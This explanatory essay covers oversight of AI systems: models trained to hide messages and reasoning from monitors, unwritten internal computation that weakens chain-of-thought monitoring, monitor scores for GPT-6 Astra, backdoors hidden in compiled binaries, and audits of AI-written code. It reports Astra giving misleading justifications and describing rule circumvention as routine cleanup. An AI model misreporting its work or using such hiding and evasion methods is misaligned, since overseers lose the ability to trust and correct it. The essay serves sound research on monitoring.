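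In one reinforcement learning run, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to hide messages almost perfectly within about 100 steps. On hidden reasoning, it got 69% of the intermediate results right after 760 steps, while guessing would have got 50%. It always got the first result right but was close to guessing from the third onward. Schulz and colleagues saw the same pattern in models they had instructed but not trained to do this. They think such models work out the first few results internally and write them down, but don't use the hidden text to continue the reasoning.

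One task was an exception because its answers were unusually easy to hide information in. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that kept track of all 24 steps of a hidden problem after seeing only instructions and examples. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any reasoning. In a separate training run on this task, the researchers told a much larger model how it could hide its reasoning, but rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model adopted the method and was always right by training step 30. A model's failure on one task is therefore weak evidence about what it could do on another.

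These experiments measured what models can do when people ask or train them to hide things. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, likewise reports no evidence of it in that model, though the model is harder to monitor in other ways. OpenAI infers that the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

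That is consistent with the poor results in the two studies. But how strong this evidence is depends on how OpenAI looked, since reading transcripts could reveal clumsy hiding and miss a perfect code. Comparing two readers on the tasks that worry OpenAI most would provide stronger evidence, if the company could find a sentinel about as capable as Astra that hadn't learned the same code.

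## Computation that is never written down

Every language model does part of its reasoning in internal vectors before it writes anything. An overseer with access to the model can record these vectors but can't read them. A model that can finish its reasoning this way doesn't need to hide it in text. The more reasoning a model can do internally, the less of it has to appear in the chain of thought, and the amount models can do internally rose sharply in 2026.

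### Text and vectors

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each produce one vector per token. Each layer computes a token's vector from the layer below's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the top layer's vector for the last token to choose the next token from its vocabulary, then adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

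A model can pass what it computes at one position to later positions as text or as vectors held in memory. Text goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can process it. Vectors can carry far more detail, but only layers above the one that produced them can use them. If layer 40 computes something at one position, layer 41 can use it at every later position, but layer 1 can use it only if the model writes it out as text.

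The number of layers in a model limits how long a chain of reasoning can get without text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A chain in which each step depends on the one before can then run through as many as 100,000 layers. If the model writes nothing, the longest such chain is 100 layers, however long the prompt is.

### How much a vector could hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16.6. A vector of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 160,000 bits, about as much as 9,600 tokens.

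Those figures are upper limits on how much information can be held, and the amount actually held may be smaller. Engineers often round a model's internal numbers to eight bits with little effect on its answers, which suggests that at least half of the 160,000 bits contribute very little to those answers.

The model calculates the vector from the text so far, so the vector adds no Shannon information, but it can add usable information. If the vector contains the model's answer to a mathematics problem, it would be far more useful than the problem itself to anyone who could decode it. Overseers have no decoder apart from some experimental tools that turn vectors into sentences, so they are in the same position as the manager with the Georgian contract.

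### Looping the layers

A developer can lengthen the unwritten chain by adding layers, but each new layer's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) take up memory. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, reuses existing layers instead. If a model with 60 layers runs the middle 20 four times, each token passes through 120 layers with no added weights.

Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI used this method for part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the method can make models considerably more efficient. The claim about Astra came from an anonymous source quoted in *The Information*. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it.

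A model with a fixed number of loops still has to write a token and start again from it. A developer could remove that limit by feeding the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer in place of a token. The unwritten chain could then be any length, and a monitor would have no text to read. AISI calls designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal state "latent reasoning architectures", and many researchers call the result "neuralese". OpenAI has said that Astra isn't a neuralese model, and none of the reports about its loops suggest otherwise.

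Models could also communicate with each other in vectors instead of text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) covers agents that send each other vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or pass on part of the cache in which a transformer keeps its earlier vectors. An overseer of such agents might find no messages to read, even if each agent wrote out some of its own reasoning.

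### The argument from necessity

A model's limited depth helps overseers because, when a task takes more dependent steps than the model can carry out between two tokens, it has to write intermediate results as text, where a monitor may be able to read them. An overseer can therefore learn something from the absence of a plan in the text. In large part for this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by about forty researchers, calls readable reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

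The argument covers only misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought. A model may need very little thought to delete a file without permission. In a long job, it can also do more thinking with each token. An unwritten conclusion stays in memory, where later positions can look it up, although only layers above the one that produced it can build on it. A model that writes no chain of thought can still put some of its working into its commands or final answer. A test of unwritten reasoning has to rule that out, for example by requiring the model to answer immediately with a single number.

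An overseer needs to know how hard a task the model can do without writing anything down. The model's architecture sets a rough upper limit. Redwood Research, following Google DeepMind, calls this limit opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent computation that can take place without passing through readable text. But two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how hard a task they can do this way, so evaluators also test the ability directly.

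### Forty minutes of mathematics

Evaluators give a model problems graded by how long they take people to solve, and have it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The model's time horizon without a chain of thought is the length of problem it solves half the time. That length is a measure of how hard the problem is for a person, and the model answers in far less time.

In December 2026, AISI reported that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. AISI's earlier figures, which appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned then that Astra might have seen some of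 the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon was doubling roughly every year. A single new model raised it from 3.6 minutes to 30.9, which is about three doublings.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on the same tests. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns reasoning off, but telling Astra to answer immediately had the same effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

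| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

These scores were harder to turn into a time. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, and the collection had too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers thought that implausible, so they added ten imaginary tests, with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, but with only one imaginary test it was over an hour. They think the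 true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That agrees with AISI's figures, but much of the agreement depends on which imaginary tests were chosen, and one commenter asked what evidence supported them. The scores in the table don't depend on that choice, and they are enough to show that Astra does far more without writing than GPT-5.5 did.

Astra is also much less reliable than one might infer from a figure of 40 minutes. The estimate that gives 19 minutes for problems it solves half the time gives about a minute and a half for problems it solves 80% of the time. A plan that depends on three unwritten steps, each of which succeeds half the time, works one time in eight.

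Meaningless text can raise the score further. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave it 500 or more extra positions at which to calculate in parallel, without lengthening the chain of layers or providing any information about the problems. Jose suspected that the strange words in models' reasoning work similarly.

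The tests don't measure planning, so nobody knows how well 40 minutes of mathematics translates into it. One commenter on the estimate argued that a person needs only a few minutes to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that even an hour wouldn't be enough for serious long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if the companies were competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. It is reasonable to expect a shorter horizon for planning than for mathematics, because mathematical reasoning is unusually compact and a plan to act in the world has to deal with facts that the model learns only as it goes along.

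### What Astra's reasoning leaves out

OpenAI tested whether this ability makes Astra harder to monitor in practice. Once Astra has finished a task, another model acts as the monitor and has to answer a question about how Astra behaved. In one type of test, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a patient's opinion to a medical question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected Astra's answer.

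The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches 100% but clears none, so it scores zero.

OpenAI ran the monitor with three kinds of access. The monitor generally scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it read only the chain of thought, and it also scored lower on Astra when it read both the reasoning and the actions. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions and final answers, in some tests because Astra's answers acknowledged the influence more openly.

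OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, more of which are empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap closed for the longer ones. This is what we would expect from the argument from necessity, since a model that needs to write less reveals less, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

Some of the decline has a different cause: the reasoning is readable but can still mislead a monitor about what happened. In the tests with patients' opinions, Astra's answers shifted in response to the opinion, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification, even when it reasoned at greater length. When it got around the rules of an impossible coding task, it tended to describe this as routine code cleanup, whereas Sol said more plainly that it was bypassing a restriction.

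AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of the two previous models and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. AISI could still generally understand it, and expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense with more context. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible as a long task goes on. Customers depend on summaries of the reasoning, but as many as 80% of these were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, and a decoder would not help customers who have no text to decode.

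OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers the model better behaved than Sol, and it describes a model's alignment as the main protection against harm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the two trends as a seesaw, but they aren't entirely separate, because some of the evidence of good behaviour comes from monitors. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Part of that difference could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. To explain all of it, the monitor's catch rate for serious misbehaviour would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, which seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data.

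### Architecture or ability

News that Astra used recurrent depth broke two days before the model's release. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in one step.

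The reply is reassuring about the length of the unwritten chain, but not about what Astra can do with it. If depth were all that mattered, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 shouldn't be able to do 40-minute problems when no earlier model got past 6 minutes. Better training, a larger model, or both must also have contributed. The comparison with GPT-4 also leaves out the models in between. If GPT-5.6 Sol is shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as its predecessor. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra runs its loop three or four times, but OpenAI has not given outsiders enough detail to check this.

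Some people attribute this unwritten computation to greater ability rather than architecture. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and moving to a larger model would have the same effect. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It found that this control rose together with the ability to work without writing. If both rose for the same reason, architecture probably caused neither, but the correlation can't establish that they share a cause.

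According to 凤凰网, Google has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. This fits the same explanation, although nobody has suggested that Argon's design resembles Astra's.

The pattern of Astra's gains gives some support to the other side. Many of the largest gains were on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as chains of look-ups, and extra depth should help most on these tasks. But sudoku also takes many dependent steps, and Astra barely improved at it.

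A fairer test would compare two models of similar general ability, only one of which is looped. Redwood Research suggests a version that companies could run routinely: plot how much models' ability to reason without writing it down has usually risen as overall ability has increased, then check whether a new method raises it by more than that. If Astra fits the earlier trend, the people who attribute its unwritten reasoning to its overall ability are right.

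It would be worse in one respect if better models need to write less whatever their architecture, because monitorability would then fall at every company that improves its models, and a promise to avoid loops wouldn't prevent it. If the loops are the cause, companies can stop using them, though they might not want to, because extra loops add depth without adding weights. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports fears that OpenAI has started a race towards more recurrence, but adds that the development would be much less concerning if this kind of architecture gains little from more loops.

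### Whether to give up readable reasoning

Before Astra, experts already disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures would become dominant. This was one of the disagreements AISI found when it interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (Taylor et al., May 2026). AISI didn't conduct a poll and gives no count for either side. The report recommends that developers keep both reasoning and memory in text where possible. By December, after further testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

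The strictest view is that developers should never make reasoning harder to monitor, even slightly, in return for better performance. Hashim reports that some people want this to be a norm for companies, and so regard any such step as a point of no return. A flat rule avoids arguments about how much loss is too much. But if ordinary improvements also reduce how much a model has to write, the rule would forbid those too, and a rule that covered only changes to architecture would miss them.

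The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a weaker position. It says that developers might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, but that legibility is one consideration among many. Few people would object to rejecting such a change. The decision is harder when a large gain in capability comes with a modest loss of legibility, and companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to describe most changes that way.

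Spending more on computing can sometimes avoid the loss. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A company could therefore offer the same ability in a more readable form at a higher price. This doesn't work when the largest model is already reasoning for as long as it can, because no smaller model could match it.

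In 2025, Pachocki and several of the critics' colleagues, including researchers from Redwood Research, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI published extensive results for Astra but disclosed much less about its architecture, so outsiders have had to guess at the number of loops.

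Redwood Research's proposal is aimed at that gap. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, including internal models at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, and have outsiders verify it. The verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements. Outside experts would regularly review each company's evidence on monitorability and run their own tests, and each company would publish a policy on how it trades off performance against monitorability. Redwood Research accepts that this would mean sharing some intellectual property.

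Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW notes that inputs and outputs are what remains when the reasoning no longer arrives as text. An official who received a difficult problem and Astra's correct answer could check the answer but would not learn how Astra reached it.

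OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify that limit in the system card. It is also looking into monitoring the vectors directly, which would make the loss of written reasoning less serious if it worked.

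## Compiled programs and code too dense or too long to follow

Engineers have much better tools for reading compiled programs than for reading a model's vectors. A programmer writes source code in a language such as C or Rust, and a compiler turns it into a file called a binary, which contains machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Most commercial software reaches its users only as binaries, so an overseer who wants to know what it does has to start from the machine code.

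### What a compiler throws away

Suppose the furniture company's website uses this C function to work out the charge for delivery:

```c
/* Trade customers get free delivery. */
int delivery_charge(struct order *o) {
    if (o->customer_type == TRADE)
        return 0;
    return 40;
}
```

Somebody who has never programmed could make a fair guess at what it does. A compiler could turn it into these 17 bytes, shown in base 16:

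```
83 7f 08 02 b8 00 00 00 00 74 05 b8 28 00 00 00 c3
```

A simple tool called a disassembler can translate each group of bytes into the name of an instruction. The first four bytes, for example, compare a stored number with 2. A decompiler then tries to rebuild C from the instructions, and might produce this:

```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1) {
    if (*(int *)(param_1 + 8) == 2)
        return 0;
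    return 40;
}
```

The decompiler has recovered the test and both possible charges. The comment and the names are gone, and the order is just an address to which the function adds 8. Nothing in the bytes shows that the number stored there represents a type of customer, that 2 means trade, or that 40 is in pounds. A hospital's function that adds 40 points to a patient's risk score unless the patient is in group 2 could compile to the same bytes. No decompiler could determine from those bytes which of the two functions the programmer wrote, though a reader might guess from the rest of the program.

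Compilation preserves a function's behaviour in full, because the processor has to execute it. A binary therefore contains everything about what the program will do, but a person without tools can use hardly any of that information. A decompiler creates usable information, much as decryption does.

Real programs are harder to read than this one. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* that compilers make code faster by merging functions, writing out loops as repeated blocks and reordering instructions. The article shows a backdoor as bytes, instructions and decompiled C. In the C version, the step that copies the attacker's command has become a loop that moves eight bytes at a time between variables with names like `puVar26`. A programmer could parse every line and still take a while to work out the code's purpose.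 The best clue is `system`, the name of a standard function that runs commands, which survived because the program has to request that function by name.

Decompilers can also fail outright. Grabowski and colleagues tried three tools on Caddy, a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra, which is free, took 40 minutes to load the file and didn't return correct data. Radare2, also free, loaded it in six minutes but produced poor code. IDA Pro, a commercial product, loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. A reader with only the free tools would have lacked a good decoder.

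Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem is about behaviour, so it applies to source code as much as to machine code. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "yes", it could also tell whether any given program P finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "yes", because the new program prints "yes" only if P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for all programs, whether a program finishes. Real computers have limited memory, so the question can be answered for them in principle, but not in any realistic time. Rice's theorem rules out only a general procedure that always gives the right answer. A reader can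 still work out what `delivery_charge` does, a checker can answer "don't know" in hard cases, and a programmer can supply a proof for a machine to check.

### Looking for backdoors

Quesma, a software company, built a benchmark called BinaryAudit with Michał Kowalczyk, an expert in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They took open-source network software, such as web servers, and added backdoors that a skilled person could spot fairly easily. They then gave AI agents the compiled programs and reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that contained it.

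The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Models also reported backdoors in 28% of clean programs. In November 2026, the best scores on Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, still came from models released by early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% and raised no false alarms.

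False alarms matter because most software is clean. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, a batch of 100,000 would contain 100 bad programs. An agent with Gemini's rates would catch 49 of them and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2's perfect record doesn't show that it meets this standard, since the benchmark has only 33 tasks of all kinds.

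In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It listed the functions the server imports from the operating system and noticed `popen`, which runs commands. It traced the use of `popen` to a function whose name, `li_check_debug_header`, had survived compilation, and flagged that function as suspicious before decompiling it.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a more obvious case. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that helps computers join a network, so that it would run any command arriving in a certain kind of message. The agent found the right function and recognised that it ran a command, but assumed this was a normal feature and didn't check where the command came from. It lacked skill, or at least thoroughness. A better decompiler wouldn't have helped, because the agent had parsed the code correctly. Knowing the program may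 have made the mistake easier to make, since the unmodified dnsmasq does run scripts.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that one server would run the text of a setting as a command, but the source code only reads that setting as a number. This looks like false parsing, and anyone who relied on the agent's report would have been wrong too.

### Newer models, and programs that resist reading

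*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on harder programs. Its benchmark, SRE-Bench, had appeared earlier as Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026). The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled each program in several ways, producing 262 binaries, each with six tasks, such as decoding files in an unknown format or reversing the damage done by malware.

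GPT-5.6 Sol could fully reverse engineer a lightly altered version of gzip, a well-known compression program, in about ten minutes for about $2, but a private compression program took it about 95 minutes and $31. BinaryAudit's scores may therefore overstate how well the same models would do on unfamiliar software.

In the public test, which capped each run at six hours, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the binaries on which it produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra did so for 82.3%, but it often refused on safety grounds, which left only 181 binaries to grade. With its safeguards off and no spending limit, Astra solved 88.0% of all the binaries in a single attempt, and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts.

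None of the tasks involved finding a backdoor. The closest were in the games, where an agent had to trigger hidden features that ordinary play never reaches. Astra solved all but about two of the 262 binaries within four attempts, so it must have found the hidden features in nearly all the games. That is far better than any result on Quesma's leaderboard, though the agents knew that each game had something to find.

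Spence and colleagues also compared binaries with and without protections against analysis, such as code that stays encrypted until it runs. The programs and tasks stayed the same, so the comparison changes little besides the medium. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.33 out of 6 without the protections and 0.32 with them. It could understand these programs but lacked a way to decode the protected versions. Astra lost only 0.10 points, though it spent 1.5 times as much for each point it earned.

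More reasoning can help a model build a decoder, as it did with the Sun and Moon code. In the internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries in one attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum. Some failures that seem to show a model can't read binaries are therefore due to too little reasoning.

An overseer would still have trouble using Astra's results. On 69 binaries, Astra succeeded in some of its four attempts and failed in others. The researchers could tell which attempts had succeeded only because their grader had the answers. Someone investigating an unknown program might get four conflicting accounts and have no answers to check them against.

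### People with and without a model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, measured how much a language model helps people reverse engineer software. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two compiled programs of about 450 lines each. Everyone used IDA Pro's decompiler. On one of the two programs, chosen at random, participants could also ask a model to summarise functions, suggest names or look for security flaws. The researchers scored each participant's written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the time taken.

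With a model, novices earned points about 98% faster, and their rate was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experts'. The experts gained little or nothing. Both groups had the same decompiler, so the original gap between them came mostly from skill, and the model seems to have supplied some of what the novices lacked. The model was particularly good at recognising standard algorithms, and suggested suitable names for 85% of the functions that implemented them, compared with 66% for people. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and a study of this size could have missed a modest gain for experts.

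The models also misled three participants, who reported a memory bug that didn't exist after a model had suggested it. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Participants who asked the models to find security flaws more often tended to score lower, though people who were already stuck may have asked more.

Newer models can do the whole job without a person. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models the same two programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the ten best human participants to within one point out of seven. They took about 11 minutes per program, while those people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it.

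The researchers then repeated the test with the original source in place of decompiled code, which is in effect the translation test. The three best models looked at less of the code than before but understood the programs about as well. For programs of this size, they can read decompiled code nearly as well as source, so parsing isn't what limits them.

Each page of a long program can be as readable as a page of a short one, but the whole program may not fit in a model's working memory. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and checked whether each would fit in the memory of a model that can hold a million tokens. The share that didn't fit ranged from 1.9% for Linux system programs to 39.1% for Windows applications. The best agents had worked by fetching nearly all the code and rarely looking at any of it twice, which they can't do with a program that doesn't fit. For such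 programs, an agent needs more memory or a better way to choose what to read. A better decompiler would help only by making the code shorter.

### When the source is clean and the program isn't

Reading the source avoids decompiling, but the computer runs the binary. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how an attack can make the binary differ from the source without leaving any trace in the source. The attack works because developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version.

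1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and puts the original source back.

From then on, compiling the clean login program produces one that accepts the secret password, and recompiling the clean compiler produces another infected compiler. An expert could read every line of both sources and find nothing wrong. However well the expert reads, oversight fails at its first step, which is getting access to the compiled version that actually runs.

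Reproducible builds are a partial remedy. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler records details like the date or a folder name. If a project removes these differences, anyone who compiles its source with the same tools should get the same bytes. Several people can then compile it independently and compare their results with the published binary. This would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the binary after compilation, as state-sponsored attackers did with the text editor Notepad++, according to Grabowski and colleagues. It wouldn't reveal Thompson's attack if everyone used the same infected compiler, because they would all get the same infected result.

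Diverse double-compiling, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler's method, uses a second, unrelated compiler, *T*. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler and *A* its binary, and suppose that *A* produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles *s*.

1. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*.
2. Compile *s* again with *B*, and call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, byte by byte.

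*B* will look different from *A*, because *T* has its own way of producing machine code. But if *A*, like *B*, is a faithful translation of *s*, the two should behave identically and produce the same bytes when they compile *s*. Compiling *s* with *A* produces *A* again, and compiling it with *B* produces *C*, so *A* and *C* should match. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, they won't match unless *T* contains the same attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed an attack planted in a small one.

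Nobody has to read machine code to make this comparison, but somebody still has to read the source, *s*, because a backdoor there would pass the comparison. For GCC, that means reading millions of lines. The method doesn't carry over to AI models themselves. Repeating a training run exactly could show that a model's weights came from its stated training data and code, but nobody can tell from the data and code how the model will behave.

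### Readable code in unreadable amounts

AI now produces source code much faster than people can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, supervised by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.) If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read that much code, or roughly eight months of full-time work. Reading it all within 11 eight-hour days would take about 15 people. Any competent Rust programmer could parse the code, so the main constraint on review is time.

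The programmer Willison (2026) praised the process, which included trial runs and adversarial review. Willison also searched the binary of Claude's coding tool for readable text and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which had survived compilation. From this, Willison concluded that the port was running on millions of devices less than two weeks after Sumner described it.

Many developers now accept AI-written code after watching what it does, without reading it line by line. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) treats this as the defining feature of vibe coding. Checking code this way should work better for a port than for most projects, because the old program shows how the new one ought to behave. But ordinary use wouldn't reveal a backdoor like the one in BinaryAudit's web server, which behaves normally until somebody sends it a secret header.

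Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024, equally thorough review would now take more than 45 hours a day.

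Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, known as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced, and thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Lack of time then has much the same effect as having no way to decode the code, because people know it only through a model's account, although they can still open any file and check.

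Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier level on code without detectable AI use, and to 36% on code with it. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures are averages over different groups. Reviewers who had run out of time would produce this pattern, but comments may also have become rarer because AI tools catch more problems first.

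### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. The audits are meant for companies developing the most advanced AI. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks and studies a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The auditor then calls in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, giving them too little notice to learn it from scratch.

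The meeting resembles an oral thesis exam and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. No one has to know everything, but each important aspect must have someone who can answer questions about it. The auditors check whether the team understood the work when they approved it, so studying it just before the meeting doesn't count.

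The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the design, the main choices in the code and the process behind them, and good familiarity with the results. They then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling less important gaps. After a fail, the contributors stop developing that piece of work, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the gap is closed. If a team keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, because fear of one would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

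A company wouldn't need many audits to notice a general loss of understanding. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if *f* is 25%, and 90 if *f* is 5%. Random audits are poor at finding a rare act of sabotage. If one contribution in 1,000 contained a backdoor, 17 audits would have a 1.7% chance of even selecting it. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing riskier work, but a team could explain the design of a program like dnsmasq very well without knowing about seven lines that an agent had added.

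Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company yet. They would slow development to the speed at which people can understand it, which is largely their purpose, but competition gives companies a strong reason to weaken them. People may also have learned what they know about the code from a model's explanation, which could be wrong. The auditors read the work themselves and could catch the error, but they may also use AI to prepare.

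The audits are best suited to code that people could read if they took the time. They don't require anyone to explain what happens inside a trained model or why it behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

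## Methods in which a judge rates, labels or monitors

A comprehension audit takes about 90 minutes and covers one contribution. Developers need far more verdicts than these audits can supply to train and supervise a model, so they collect short ones, such as ratings, labels or alarms. Each is supposed to come from a judge who has read the material, but a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show whether the judge could read it.

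### Human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read several answers to the same request and choose the best, or give each a score. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. They then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The people have to understand the answers they judge, because the reward model can learn only the qualities that affected their verdicts.

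Individual raters don't have to be very accurate. The 101 people with phrasebooks were each right 60% of the time, but their majority would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. On average, 60.6 of their labels would be correct, give or take about 5, and a majority needs only 51. With 11 people, the majority would be right 75% of the time. But if nobody can parse the contract, the majority is right 50% of the time, however many labels there are.

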